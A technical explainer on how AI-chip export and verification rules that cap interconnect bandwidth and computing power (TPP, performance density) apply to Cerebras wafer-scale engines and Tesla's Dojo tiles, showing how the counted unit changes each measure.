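# Wafer-scale and rack-scale AI systems under interconnect and cluster-size rules: what unit should be counted

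## Chips, links and the purpose of a bandwidth or cluster limit

An interconnect limit caps how fast an AI processor may exchange data with other processors, and a cluster-size limit caps how much computing power an owner may join into one system. US export controls have contained both kinds, and researchers have proposed both as parts of an international agreement on AI. Whoever drafts such a rule has to decide whether the number applies to a piece of silicon, a server, a rack or a whole building. New products have made that decision harder. Cerebras builds a processor out of most of a silicon wafer, Tesla's Dojo tile rejoins 25 separately cut pieces of silicon in one package, and NVIDIA's NVL72 connects 72 processors in one rack. In each machine, traffic that would once have run between separate products stays inside a single one, so a limit on traffic between products may not apply to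 it.

### Why training moves so much data

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights over many steps. In each step, the processors run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and compare its predictions with the real text. They then work backwards through the same calculation (the backward pass) to find the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Finally, they update the weights.

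A large AI model can need more memory than one processor has. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, which fill about 1.34 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. It therefore takes ten H200s just to hold one copy of the weights, before any training.

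*Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of very large chips, describes two ways to divide training among processors. In data parallelism, each processor (or each tightly linked group) holds a full copy of the weights and works on its own share of the text. The copies must pool their gradients at every step, in an operation called all-reduce, to keep their weights the same. In model parallelism, developers divide the model, either by splitting individual layers (tensor parallelism) or by giving whole layers to different processors (pipeline parallelism). The links then carry mainly activations, the intermediate results that one part of the model passes to the next. Large runs combine the two methods. Dozens or a few hundred processors share one copy of the model over very fast links, and data parallelism repeats that group many times.

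Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the traffic between such groups, using DeepSeek-R1 as their example. At each training step, a group must send 1.34 TB of gradients and receive as much again. If a step lasts 10 seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, the traffic averages about 260 GB/s. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, doesn't require this traffic because separate copies of the model don't need to exchange data. Each group only takes in and sends out tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At 10,000 tokens per second per processor and two bytes per token, a group of 72 processors needs about 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s). Training therefore needs well over 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

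They also measured the gap on a far smaller system of two servers, each with two of NVIDIA's older A100 processors. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB/s during training and about 10 KB/s during inference. This ratio is also near 100,000, which is partly coincidence because the models, the step times and the load on the inference servers all differ from the worked example. Still, a gap that wide leaves plenty of room for error.

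Faster links also shorten training, up to a point. Hu and colleagues modelled a training run of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 processors in groups of 256. Raising the links inside each group from 900 GB/s to 2 TB/s cut the theoretical training time by 36.9%. But in the simulations in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), workloads such as xAI's Grok-1 run at nearly the same speed over a wide range of network bandwidths, then slow sharply below a certain point. If that pattern holds generally, a bandwidth cap set within that range would add compliance work but barely slow training.

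### From the die to the data-centre network

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Its size is limited by the area that a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern with light, can expose at once. A package is the housing that holds one or more dies and reaches the buyer as a single part. A server, also called a node, contains several packages and the ordinary computer processors that manage them. A rack is a cabinet of servers.

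The scale-up domain is the group of processors joined by the fastest links available, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, whether they sit in one box or several. The scale-out network is the slower network that joins those groups into a cluster. For the H100, the scale-up domain was typically a server of eight processors. In the NVL72, it is the rack. NVIDIA says each processor in the rack has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, more than 14 times that of PCIe Gen5, the general-purpose connection inside computers.

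Bandwidth drops at nearly every boundary on the way out. The wires inside a die carry the most by far, and the H200's peak arithmetic rate gives a rough idea of how much. The processor can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and each one takes two inputs of two bytes, so its arithmetic units consume inputs at some 2,000 TB/s. (Much of that is the same value used over and over from a store right beside the arithmetic unit, so the longer wires on the die carry less.)

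| Where the data travel | Example | Approximate bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a die | Inputs to the H200's arithmetic units, at peak | 2,000,000 |
| Between a processor die and the memory in its package | H200 | 4,800 |
| Across one edge of a die to its neighbour | Tesla's D1, the die in a Dojo tile | 2,000 |
| Between packages in a scale-up domain | NVLink, per processor, in the NVL72 | 1,800 |
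| Between packages in a scale-up domain | NVLink, per H100, in a server | 900 |
| Between servers, over the scale-out network | InfiniBand, per H100 | 100 |

The NVLink and InfiniBand figures are the sum of sending and receiving bandwidth. Distance explains much of the decline in bandwidth. Designers can pack connections more tightly between dies that sit side by side, so Hu and colleagues call shorter distances the fundamental way to raise bandwidth between processors, and manufacturers keep trying to put more silicon in one package.

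### Why regulators looked at the links

The steep drop in bandwidth at the edge of the scale-up domain suggested a way to slow large training runs without taking processors away from anyone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that would leave communication unrestricted within a pre-authorised number of chips and drastically limit it beyond them. In principle, such a limit is narrower than denying chips to a whole country or company, which also blocks every harmless use. It is also easy to check on paper, since a Lawfare article on compute governance lists a chip's communication bandwidth among the quantities that are easy to measure.

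*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets the aim of making large training runs take, for example, 100 times longer than they would on the same processors with fast links. For DeepSeek-R1, stretching a 10-second training step to 1,000 seconds would require a cap of about 1.3 GB/s in each direction for each group. The same group needs only about 1.4 MB/s for inference, roughly a thousandth as much. A regulator could therefore set a cap well above what inference uses and still severely slow ordinary training.

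The margin is much smaller for training methods that let each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one such method, DiLoCo, traffic between their two servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sastry and colleagues worry that a cap could also slow workloads it was not meant to restrict, and they call hardware-based enforcement measures as a whole highly speculative.

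The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and applies export controls, had to decide which processors are good enough for training to need a licence, and fast links are one sign that a processor is. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) lists device bandwidth and two measures of computing power among the limits in recent US rules. BIS has also requested public comment on technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train a dangerous model, in a request quoted by Sastry and colleagues.

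### The same hardware, two bandwidths

External bandwidth is the rate at which data can cross the edge of the counted unit, which is the object a rule's numerical limit applies to. This definition is harder to apply than it looks.

In a server with eight processors that have the links of an H100, each processor can exchange 900 GB/s with the other seven over NVLink and another 100 GB/s with the rest of the cluster over InfiniBand. If a rule counts processors, each has an external bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s. If it counts servers, the NVLink traffic is internal, and the server's external bandwidth is eight times 100 GB/s, or 800 GB/s. With the same wiring and a hypothetical ceiling of 850 GB/s, each processor would be over the limit, but the server would be under it despite having eight times the computing power of one processor.

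The edge can also be drawn further in, around the processor die. An H200 exchanges 4,800 GB/s with the memory in its own package, so a rule that counted everything crossing the edge of the die would give a figure several times higher than one that measured at the package. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) draws the edge in two places and adds up traffic in two ways. One entry sums the traffic in both directions over all the inputs and outputs of an integrated circuit, but leaves out traffic to volatile memory, which needs power to hold its contents. Another entry, for equipment that joins computers together, counts the rate of each link in one direction only and exempts backplanes and buses, the wiring that connects the parts inside a cabinet.

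A bandwidth limit has no meaning until its drafters decide what unit to count, and every choice misclassifies some designs.

### Measuring computing power

The same question arises for limits on computing power, where US rules use two measures. One is total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of two is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so datasheet rates usually include it already. The H200's datasheet rate is 989.5 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832.

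BIS's technical notes rule out some obvious ways to manipulate a chip's TPP. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. If it can run faster by skipping zeros in sparse data, its rate on dense data is used instead. Multiplying by bit length also puts different number formats on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800.

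Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. That area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding cheap silicon from an older process. With an illustrative applicable die area of 800 mm², the H200 would have a density of 19.8. BIS added the measure to stop buyers from getting around a TPP limit by combining smaller chips to match a restricted one.

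The eight-processor server shows how differently the three measures behave. Give each of its processors the TPP of an H200 and the same illustrative 800 mm²:

| Measure | Each processor counted separately | All eight counted as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| External bandwidth | 1,000 GB/s | 800 GB/s |
| TPP | 15,832 | 126,656 |
| Performance density | 19.8 | 19.8 |

TPP adds up, so a larger counted unit reaches a TPP ceiling sooner. It is less likely to reach a ceiling on external bandwidth, because the fastest links become internal to the unit. Performance density does not change with the size of the unit. A limit on it is therefore hard to evade by cutting a chip into pieces, but one small chip also has the same performance density as a warehouse full of them.

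The 2023 rule would never produce the right-hand TPP figure, because its definition adds up only the processing units on a single integrated circuit. The entry for computers, 4A090, covers a machine if any one chip inside it is over the limit, however many chips there are. BIS did not start adding up TPP across a whole data centre until much later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule that does this and also combines sites that their operators run as one linked system.

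## Cerebras: one processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras Systems, of Sunnyvale, California, sells an integrated circuit called the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE) that covers about two-thirds of a silicon wafer. Other manufacturers would cut the same silicon into dozens of dies. Cerebras launched the first WSE in 2019. The WSE-3 followed in 2024, inside a machine called the CS-3. In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3 Turbo, the same design at twice the clock speed, and put three of them in a rack called the CS-4.

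### Keeping the wafer in one piece

A lithography machine can print at most 858 mm² at a time, so chipmakers print a wafer as a grid of identical rectangles and saw along the narrow strips between them, called scribe lines. The WSE also starts as a grid, with 12 by 7 dies of about 550 mm² each, or 84 in total, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). Cerebras then runs wires across the scribe lines, a technique that Hu and colleagues call field stitching. These wires lie in the upper metal layers and span less than a millimetre, and the second-generation wafer has over a million of them, according to Cerebras (2023).

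The wires extend each die's mesh of cores into the next die. A WSE-3 die has about 10,700 small cores, each with its own memory and a router that connects it to its four neighbours. Andrew Feldman, the company's chief executive, told AIwire (2019) that software cannot detect which die it is running on.

A single defect could ruin a chip this large, whereas a manufacturer of ordinary chips can throw away one bad die and sell the rest. Cerebras therefore makes the cores tiny (about 0.04 mm² on the WSE-2) and includes spares. Xie and colleagues count 970,000 cores on a WSE-3, of which 900,000 are switched on. Cerebras also orders special masks, the stencils used in lithography, for the upper metal layers of each batch of wafers, so that the wiring bypasses the bad cores. Nearly every wafer ends up usable, while the share of good dies is typically well below half for conventional processors close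 to the maximum die size.

The wafer receives power through one face and is cooled through the other. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts. In the CS-3, 84 power converters, one for each die, sit on the far side of the circuit board and push current through it to the silicon. A copper plate with water channels presses against the other face. The board and the silicon expand by different amounts as they warm up, enough to crack an ordinary package, so a flexible connector joins them. This arrangement leaves the wafer's edges for data. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the new machine's data modules sit along the top and bottom edges.

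### The published figures

Cerebras publishes most of the numbers below. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) compares the three generations and gives their bandwidths in bytes.

| Per wafer | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area (mm²) | over 46,000 | 46,225 | 46,225 |
| Cores | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
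| On-wafer memory (GB) | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 20 | 21 | 43.2 |
| Fabric bandwidth, core to core (PB/s) | 27.5 | 26.8 | 53.5 |
| Headline 16-bit rating (petaflops) | 75 | 125 | 250 |
| Network bandwidth of the machine, one direction (GB/s) | not listed | 150 | 300 |

A petabyte per second (PB/s) is a million GB/s, and a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

Cerebras gives the total fabric bandwidth as 220 petabits per second for the WSE-2 and 214 petabits per second for the WSE-3. *DABench-LLM* (2026) and *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) print almost the same numbers in petabytes, which makes their figures eight times too high. A rough calculation supports the figure in petabits. Each core on the WSE-2 can send and receive 32 bits per clock cycle on each of four links, or 256 bits in all. With 850,000 cores running at 1.1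 billion cycles per second, this gives about 240 petabits per second.

The figure is also a sum over very short hops, so a piece of data that travels across 100 cores is counted 100 times. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) nonetheless compares the Turbo's 53.5 PB/s with 260 TB/s for NVLink in a rack of 72 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, and concludes that the wafer has more than 200 times as much bandwidth. The NVLink figure leaves out everything that moves inside a GPU.

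A fairer comparison uses the traffic that crosses from one die to another. In his conference talk *Wafer-Scale AI*, Cerebras's chief technology officer, Sean Lie (2024), gave 2,880 GB/s for each WSE-3 die and 242 TB/s for all 84, adding sending and receiving together as NVIDIA does. The Turbo should reach about twice that if the links between dies speed up along with the clock, which would give it about double the bandwidth of the Rubin rack.

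The die figure also shows how much depends on whether the wafer is cut. If Cerebras cut the WSE-3 into its 84 dies and kept the links between them working, each die would be a chip with 2,880 GB/s of external bandwidth, about three times an H100's NVLink.

### What leaves the wafer

The CS-3 connects to other machines through twelve Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second, or 150 GB/s in total. Ethernet ratings count one direction, so adding both directions, as the NVLink figures do, gives 300 GB/s, about 1/800 of the bandwidth between the dies. For the CS-4, the two-way total is 600 GB/s per wafer, which happens to equal the limit BIS set for chips in October 2022.

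These figures describe the whole machine, but a chip rule applies to the chip. The wafer has its own electrical connections to the circuit board. Xie and colleagues explain that the signals go from there to FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, which convert them to Ethernet. The October 2022 limit applied to the combined data rate of a chip's inputs and outputs. On a plain reading, it therefore covered the rate between the wafer and the FPGAs, not the rate of the Ethernet ports.

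Cerebras's specifications give the machine's input and output bandwidth but no separate rate for the wafer's own connections. Those connections must carry at least 150 GB/s each way to use the machine's ports fully, and they could be faster. In their article on the CS-4, Xie and colleagues attribute the doubling of outside bandwidth to the wafer's connections, which run faster at the higher clock speed. This suggests that the connections are not much faster than the ports, since the explanation would make little sense if they had plenty of spare capacity. A licensing officer would still want the engineering data to confirm it.

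The Ethernet ports are an even poorer guide for the CS-4, because it has a second mode, Direct Wafer Links, that connects wafers without a network switch (Cerebras, 2026).

Xie and colleagues attribute the WSE-3's low off-chip bandwidth for its size to the way Cerebras prints the wafer. Every die must have the same pattern, or the wires across the scribe lines won't meet. High-speed transmitters would therefore have to go into all 84 dies, though most dies are nowhere near an edge. The transmitters in the middle would be useless, and they would take up space and leave holes in the mesh. The WSE-3 has 0.17 GB/s of bandwidth per millimetre of edge, about 130 times less than NVIDIA's chips.

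Cerebras is trying to overcome the low external bandwidth of its wafer-scale chips by bonding a second wafer with optical links to the face of the first. If that works, a rule that treated wafer-scale chips leniently because they communicate slowly with the outside would be badly out of date.

### From 125 petaflops to a TPP

The headline rating of 125 petaflops applies to sparse data. On the WSE, the sending core filters out zeros, so the receiving core spends no time multiplying by them. Cerebras counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. It published both sparse and dense figures for the WSE-2, 75 and 7.5 petaflops, but only the sparse figure for the WSE-3, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* reports that the company withheld its arithmetic rate for years because the design trails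 leading GPUs per watt and per unit of area.

Xie and colleagues attribute an eight-to-one ratio to the WSE-3 rating, which would require seven of every eight weights to be zero. Real models may not often contain that many zeros.

BIS's technical notes call for the dense rate, which an outsider can work out. On the WSE-2, each core has four units that each do one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle:

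850,000 cores × 4 × 1.1 billion cycles per second = 3,740 trillion multiply-accumulates per second

Counting the multiplication and the addition separately gives 7.48 petaflops, which matches the company's 7.5. TPP is 2 × 3,740 × 16 bits, or about 120,000.

The WSE-3's clock speed is uncertain. Lie's slides show that each core now handles eight 16-bit numbers at once. If a core does one multiply-accumulate per number per cycle, the 900,000 cores complete 7.2 million per cycle, or 15.8 petaflops at the WSE-2's clock speed. The memory figures imply a slightly slower clock. *Stencil Computations* gives 24 bytes per core per cycle, so 21 PB/s across 900,000 cores implies 0.97 billion cycles per second, or 14 petaflops. Xie and colleagues divide 125 petaflops by eight and get 15.6. The three estimates agree to within about 13%, a difference too small to change whether the chip falls above or below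 most thresholds.

The table uses 15.6 petaflops for the WSE-3 and doubles it for the Turbo. An H100 has the same processor die and 16-bit rate as the H200, so its TPP is also about 15,832.

| Per wafer | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate (petaflops) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| TPP | 120,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 7.6 | 15.8 | 31.6 |
| Performance density (TPP per mm²) | 2.6 | 5.4 | 10.8 |

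With the sparse rating, the WSE-3 would have a TPP of two million and would appear equivalent to 126 H100s. The 8-bit mode doesn't raise TPP, because it handles at most twice as many numbers, each half as long. The WSE-3's performance density is low for such a powerful chip. An H100, with 814 mm² of silicon, has a performance density of about 19, roughly three and a half times that of the WSE-3. Half of the wafer's area is memory, which is included in the density calculation.

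The TPP of a wafer depends on which cores are counted. *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) gives about 750,000 user-accessible cores on the CS-2, against 850,000 advertised. Counting only the accessible cores would cut its TPP to about 106,000, but BIS asks for the theoretical peak, so the advertised number seems more likely to apply.

The other is power. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020) noted that the first generation's peak performance varies with clock rate and power settings as well as the number of cores. In the Turbo, better power delivery and cooling let the same 5-nanometre design run twice as fast. A WSE-3 exported with a TPP of 250,000 might therefore reach a higher TPP in a machine with better power delivery and cooling, though nobody has shown how much higher an older wafer could go.

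### Training with the weights outside the machine

A model with hundreds of billions of weights does not fit in the wafer's 44 GB of memory. For training, Cerebras uses weight streaming, which keeps the weights in a separate unit called MemoryX and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time.

In the forward pass, the activations stay spread across the cores. MemoryX sends a row of weights, and the wafer broadcasts each weight down the columns of cores that need it. Each core multiplies the weight by the activations it holds, adds the result to a running sum and discards the weight. Once the row is finished, the cores pass their partial sums along the mesh to produce the layer's output, and the next row begins. In the backward pass, the wafer sends the gradients to MemoryX, which updates the weights.

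To train on several CS-3s at once, Cerebras puts a unit called SwarmX between MemoryX and the wafers. SwarmX copies the outgoing weights to every CS-3 and adds up the gradients that come back, so training across machines is purely data-parallel.

A GPU cluster also has to split layers across processors and exchange partial results many times per step, over NVLink at 900 GB/s per H100. On a wafer, those exchanges stay on the silicon. The traffic across the wafer's edge depends on model size and hardly at all on how much text the machine processes per step, so a larger batch spreads the same traffic over more arithmetic.

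The saving applies only to traffic inside a group, not between groups, as the DeepSeek-R1 example shows. Each CS-3 would have to receive 1.34 TB of weights and send 1.34 TB of gradients per step, the same amount that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated for a whole group of GPUs. At 150 GB/s, the weights alone take nine seconds to arrive. They have to be sent again for the backward pass because the wafer has already discarded them, so a step would take about 18 seconds even if the arithmetic took no time. Each CS-3 has the computing power of 16 H100s, far less than an NVL72 rack.

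A bandwidth cap would slow even a single CS-3 training alone, because its MemoryX sits on the other side of the boundary. Under the limit of about 1.3 GB/s that would slow a group of GPUs a hundredfold, streaming the weights of DeepSeek-R1 into the machine once would take over 1,000 seconds.

Cerebras could argue that MemoryX is memory, since the October 2022 limit excluded traffic to volatile memory. But MemoryX also computes the weight updates and connects over a network, so on a plain reading it is another computer. No public ruling settles the point. If a rule counted MemoryX as part of the unit, the unit could be very large. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a maximum of 1.2 PB of external memory, enough for a model of 24 trillion weights. Typical installations have between one and a few terabytes, according to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels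 on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026).

### Measured speed and the shortage of memory

Cerebras's largest contract is now for inference. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028. Researchers outside the company have used measurements to explain why the wafer suits this work. To produce each token, a processor must read through the model's weights, so the speed for one user depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

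He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *WaferLLM*, wrote inference software for the WSE-2 and compared the chip with NVIDIA's A100, which TSMC makes on the same 7-nanometre process. The WSE-2 multiplied a matrix by a vector, the main operation in generating text, 606 times as fast. Running a complete model, it generated tokens about 38 times as fast, and the A100 used 1.7 times as much energy per token. But the WSE-2 has more than 50 times the silicon area of a GPU, so it generated fewer tokens per second per square millimetre. The researchers ran only some layers of the largest models, so their 840 tokens per second for the 72-billion-weight Qwen2 must be an extrapolation.

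Cerebras has a smaller lead in measurements of commercial services. In his talk, Lie cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found 450 tokens per second per user for Llama 3.1 70B on Cerebras, compared with 86 on the fastest service using H100 servers.

The wafer's weak point is its memory capacity. It has 44 GB of SRAM, fast memory built from transistors on the chip itself, while a current GPU package has 288 GB of slower memory stacked beside the processor. SRAM has also almost stopped shrinking, so the move from 7 to 5 nanometres gave Cerebras only 4 GB more, and the Turbo has no more than the WSE-3. A large model therefore needs many wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro needs at least 20 to work with a million tokens of context, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once.

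Cerebras places successive layers of a model on successive wafers and passes only the activations between them. For Llama 3.1 70B on four wafers, Lie puts the requirement at 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s), which is under a tenth of what the CS-3 can carry but nearly ten times the hypothetical cap of 1.3 GB/s. A cap chosen to allow inference on an NVL72 would block it on Cerebras systems if the counted unit were one wafer. Even a CS-4 rack, which holds three wafers, would be too small a unit for the biggest models. Cerebras plans to stack conventional memory chips on the wafer in the CS-6, which would let a model run on far fewer wafers.

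## Tesla's Dojo tile: 25 dies rejoined in one package

Dojo was Tesla's in-house supercomputer for training the neural networks that drive its cars. Tesla unveiled the design in 2021. Its main part is the training tile, a flat module of 25 large dies. A tile does much the same job as a Cerebras wafer because the links between its dies are nearly as fast as the wiring inside each die. But Cerebras never cuts its wafer, whereas Tesla joins separate dies during packaging. A rule could therefore count a tile as one processor or as 25.

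### How TSMC builds a tile

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Cerebras's wafers, manufactures Tesla's D1 die on a 7-nanometre process. Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma, in *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, give its area as 645 mm². The die holds 354 small processors, called nodes. Each has its own memory, totalling 440 MB across the die, and connects directly to its neighbours.

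TSMC cuts the D1 dies from the wafer, tests them, and places 25 working ones in a five-by-five grid on a carrier wafer. Thin layers of wiring connect each die to its neighbours. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production* reports that dummy pieces fill the gaps to keep the surface uniform. Chang, Kurian and colleagues, in *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, count another 40 dies in the tile that handle input and output. Power and cooling reach the dies vertically, as in Cerebras's machine, so all four edges of the tile are free for data. A tile needs 15 kilowatts, delivered at 18,000 amps.

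Testing the dies first makes defects easier to handle. A faulty D1 never gets into a tile, whereas Cerebras has to work around every flaw on its wafer. All About Circuits points out that the main remaining risk is a defect in the wiring that joins the dies. If parts fail later, software avoids dead nodes, and each die has a routing table that can send data around a dead neighbour.

Joining the dies on a wafer also saves much power. He et al. put the energy needed to move data between dies at tens of picojoules per bit over a circuit board and tenths of a picojoule per bit over a wafer. A D1 can send a total of 8 TB/s to its four neighbours. That would take 640 watts at 10 picojoules per bit, more than the 400 watts that SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo* gives for the whole die, but only 32 watts at half a picojoule per bit.

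### Bandwidth at the die, the tile and the tray

Tesla's slides give a bandwidth for each boundary but don't always make clear whether it covers one direction or both. A tile has four edges of 4.5 TB/s each, or 18 TB/s in total, but Chang and colleagues give 36 TB/s for the whole tile, so the figure for one edge must cover a single direction. The 2 TB/s at the edge of a die probably does too, since Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reported 4 TB/s when Tesla unveiled the design.

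| Boundary | One direction (TB/s) | Both directions (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Across the middle of a D1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Edge of a D1 that faces another D1 in the tile | 2 | 4 |
| Edge of a D1 on the rim of the tile | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Edge of a tile | 4.5 | 9 |
| One interface card to the Ethernet network | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Hu and colleagues compare the D1's 2 TB/s per edge with the 900 GB/s of an H100's NVLink, but this understates the difference. NVIDIA's figure is the total for the whole chip in both directions. The same total for a D1 in the middle of a tile is 16 TB/s, almost 18 times as much.

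It also has more than five times the bandwidth of a die on Cerebras's WSE-3 (2.88 TB/s), so cutting the silicon apart and rejoining it need not reduce bandwidth. But data take about 100 nanoseconds to cross from one D1 to the next, compared with half a nanosecond for a hop between nodes on the same die.

Tesla mounts the tiles in trays. TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* describes the whole system as one large, flat grid in which each node connects directly to its neighbours, even those on another tile. Tesla's slides give no separate bandwidth between trays. If the grid continues from tray to tray at full width, each pair of facing tiles can exchange 9 TB/s, and two trays that meet along a three-tile side can exchange 27 TB/s.

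The fast grid ends at interface cards, which plug into ordinary servers and carry 32 GB of memory each. The five cards serving one tile edge can together take in the full 4.5 TB/s, but they can pass on only 0.25 TB/s over Ethernet. (Talpes and colleagues give a lower Ethernet rate, 32 GB/s per card instead of 50.) Bandwidth in Dojo only halves at the edge of the package and drops sharply at the edge of the whole grid, whereas in a Cerebras system the sharp drop comes at the edge of the package.

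Tesla's training software depends on those fast tile edges. According to Chang and colleagues, the system keeps a single copy of the weights in the memory of the interface cards. The tiles receive the weights they need just before a layer runs and discard them afterwards. Every tile may hold all the weights for one layer and work on its own share of the data, while for the next layer two tiles may each hold half the weights and add up their partial results across the edge between them.

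A bandwidth cap on each tile would therefore severely slow the machine. Refilling a tile's 11 GB of memory would take more than eight seconds at 1.3 GB/s, the cap that would slow a group of GPUs a hundredfold, compared with about 2.4 milliseconds over one edge at full speed.

### One processor, 25 or a cabinet

The D1 performs 362 trillion operations per second in both its 16-bit and 8-bit formats. BIS counts the format that gives the highest TPP, so the D1's TPP is 362 × 16 = 5,792. At 32 bits it performs 22 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of 704.

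The table below shows the same hardware counted in three ways. It assumes a cabinet of 12 tiles in two trays of six, the arrangement Tesla showed in 2021.

| Measure | D1 die | Tile | Cabinet of 12 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate (petaflops) | 0.362 | 9.05 | 108.6 |
| TPP | 5,792 | 144,800 | 1,737,600 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.37 | 9.1 | 110 |
| Performance density (TPP per mm² of D1 silicon) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
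| On-chip memory (GB) | 0.44 | 11 | 132 |
| External bandwidth, both directions (TB/s) | 16 | 36 | 7 to 126 |

The cabinet's range is a rough calculation. Two trays of two by three tiles, joined along their long sides, have 14 tile edges on the outside. If all 14 connect to tiles in other cabinets, the cabinet's total bandwidth is 126 TB/s. If all 14 end in interface cards, the cabinet has the same computing power, but its 70 cards can exchange only 7 TB/s over Ethernet.

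Counting eight H100s as one server lowers the external bandwidth, but a larger Dojo unit can have more external bandwidth because the grid of dies continues past the edge of the tile. A Dojo tile has 120 times the external bandwidth of a Cerebras CS-3 despite having less computing power, so a bandwidth rule that counted packages would treat the two machines very differently. The 600 GB/s limit that BIS set in October 2022 would have covered both a single D1 die and a tile.

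The choice of unit would matter more under a limit on computing power. Under a hypothetical TPP ceiling of 10,000, each D1 would pass, but the tile would have about 14 times the permitted TPP. No official classification of the tile is public. US control lists can treat several dies on a common base as one integrated circuit, and on a plain reading this definition covers the tile.

That would not settle how to treat D1 dies shipped separately. They are finished and tested parts, so a company could ship 25 of them for someone else to join. No one could do that with the dies of a Cerebras wafer, which have never been separate. The buyer would need access to wafer-sized packaging, though, and without it the D1 dies would lose most of their advantage.

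The die and the tile have the same performance density, less than half the H100's. The tile's true value could be a little lower, because the calculation leaves out its 40 input/output dies, which would count only if they have non-planar transistors. The tile has a much higher performance density than Cerebras's WSE-2, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process. It has about 20% more TPP on roughly a third of the silicon, but only about a quarter of the memory.

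### What became of Dojo

Dojo went into service in 2023, according to TechInsights, and mass production of the tile had begun by spring 2024. Tesla's first Dojo cluster combined D1s with NVIDIA GPUs.

In August 2025 Bloomberg News' *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had ordered Dojo shut down. Its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving, and about 20 employees had already moved to a new company, DensityAI. In an 8 August post that TechSpot reproduced, Musk wrote that it made no sense for Tesla to develop two quite different chip designs. Tesla would concentrate on the AI5 and AI6, chips for its cars and robots that could also do some training.

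Two days later, Musk called Dojo 2, the planned successor, "an evolutionary dead end", as BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end* reported. He added that Dojo 3 arguably lived on as a large number of AI6 chips on one circuit board. Weeks earlier, he had expected Tesla's second cluster to be running at scale in 2026.

Musk soon revived the Dojo name, writing on 18 January 2026 that Dojo 3 would be a chip for computing in space. TechNews, a Taiwanese outlet, cited Korean press reports that Samsung might manufacture the chip and Intel might package it.

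Tesla published a new roadmap in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, the Dojo 3 chip, or D3, will combine several smaller dies with stacked memory, the kind that GPUs use. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, notes that Tesla gave no computing power, memory size, manufacturing process or date. On 22 November Musk said the AI5 will be used first in Tesla's training clusters and Optimus robots, EconoTimes reported.

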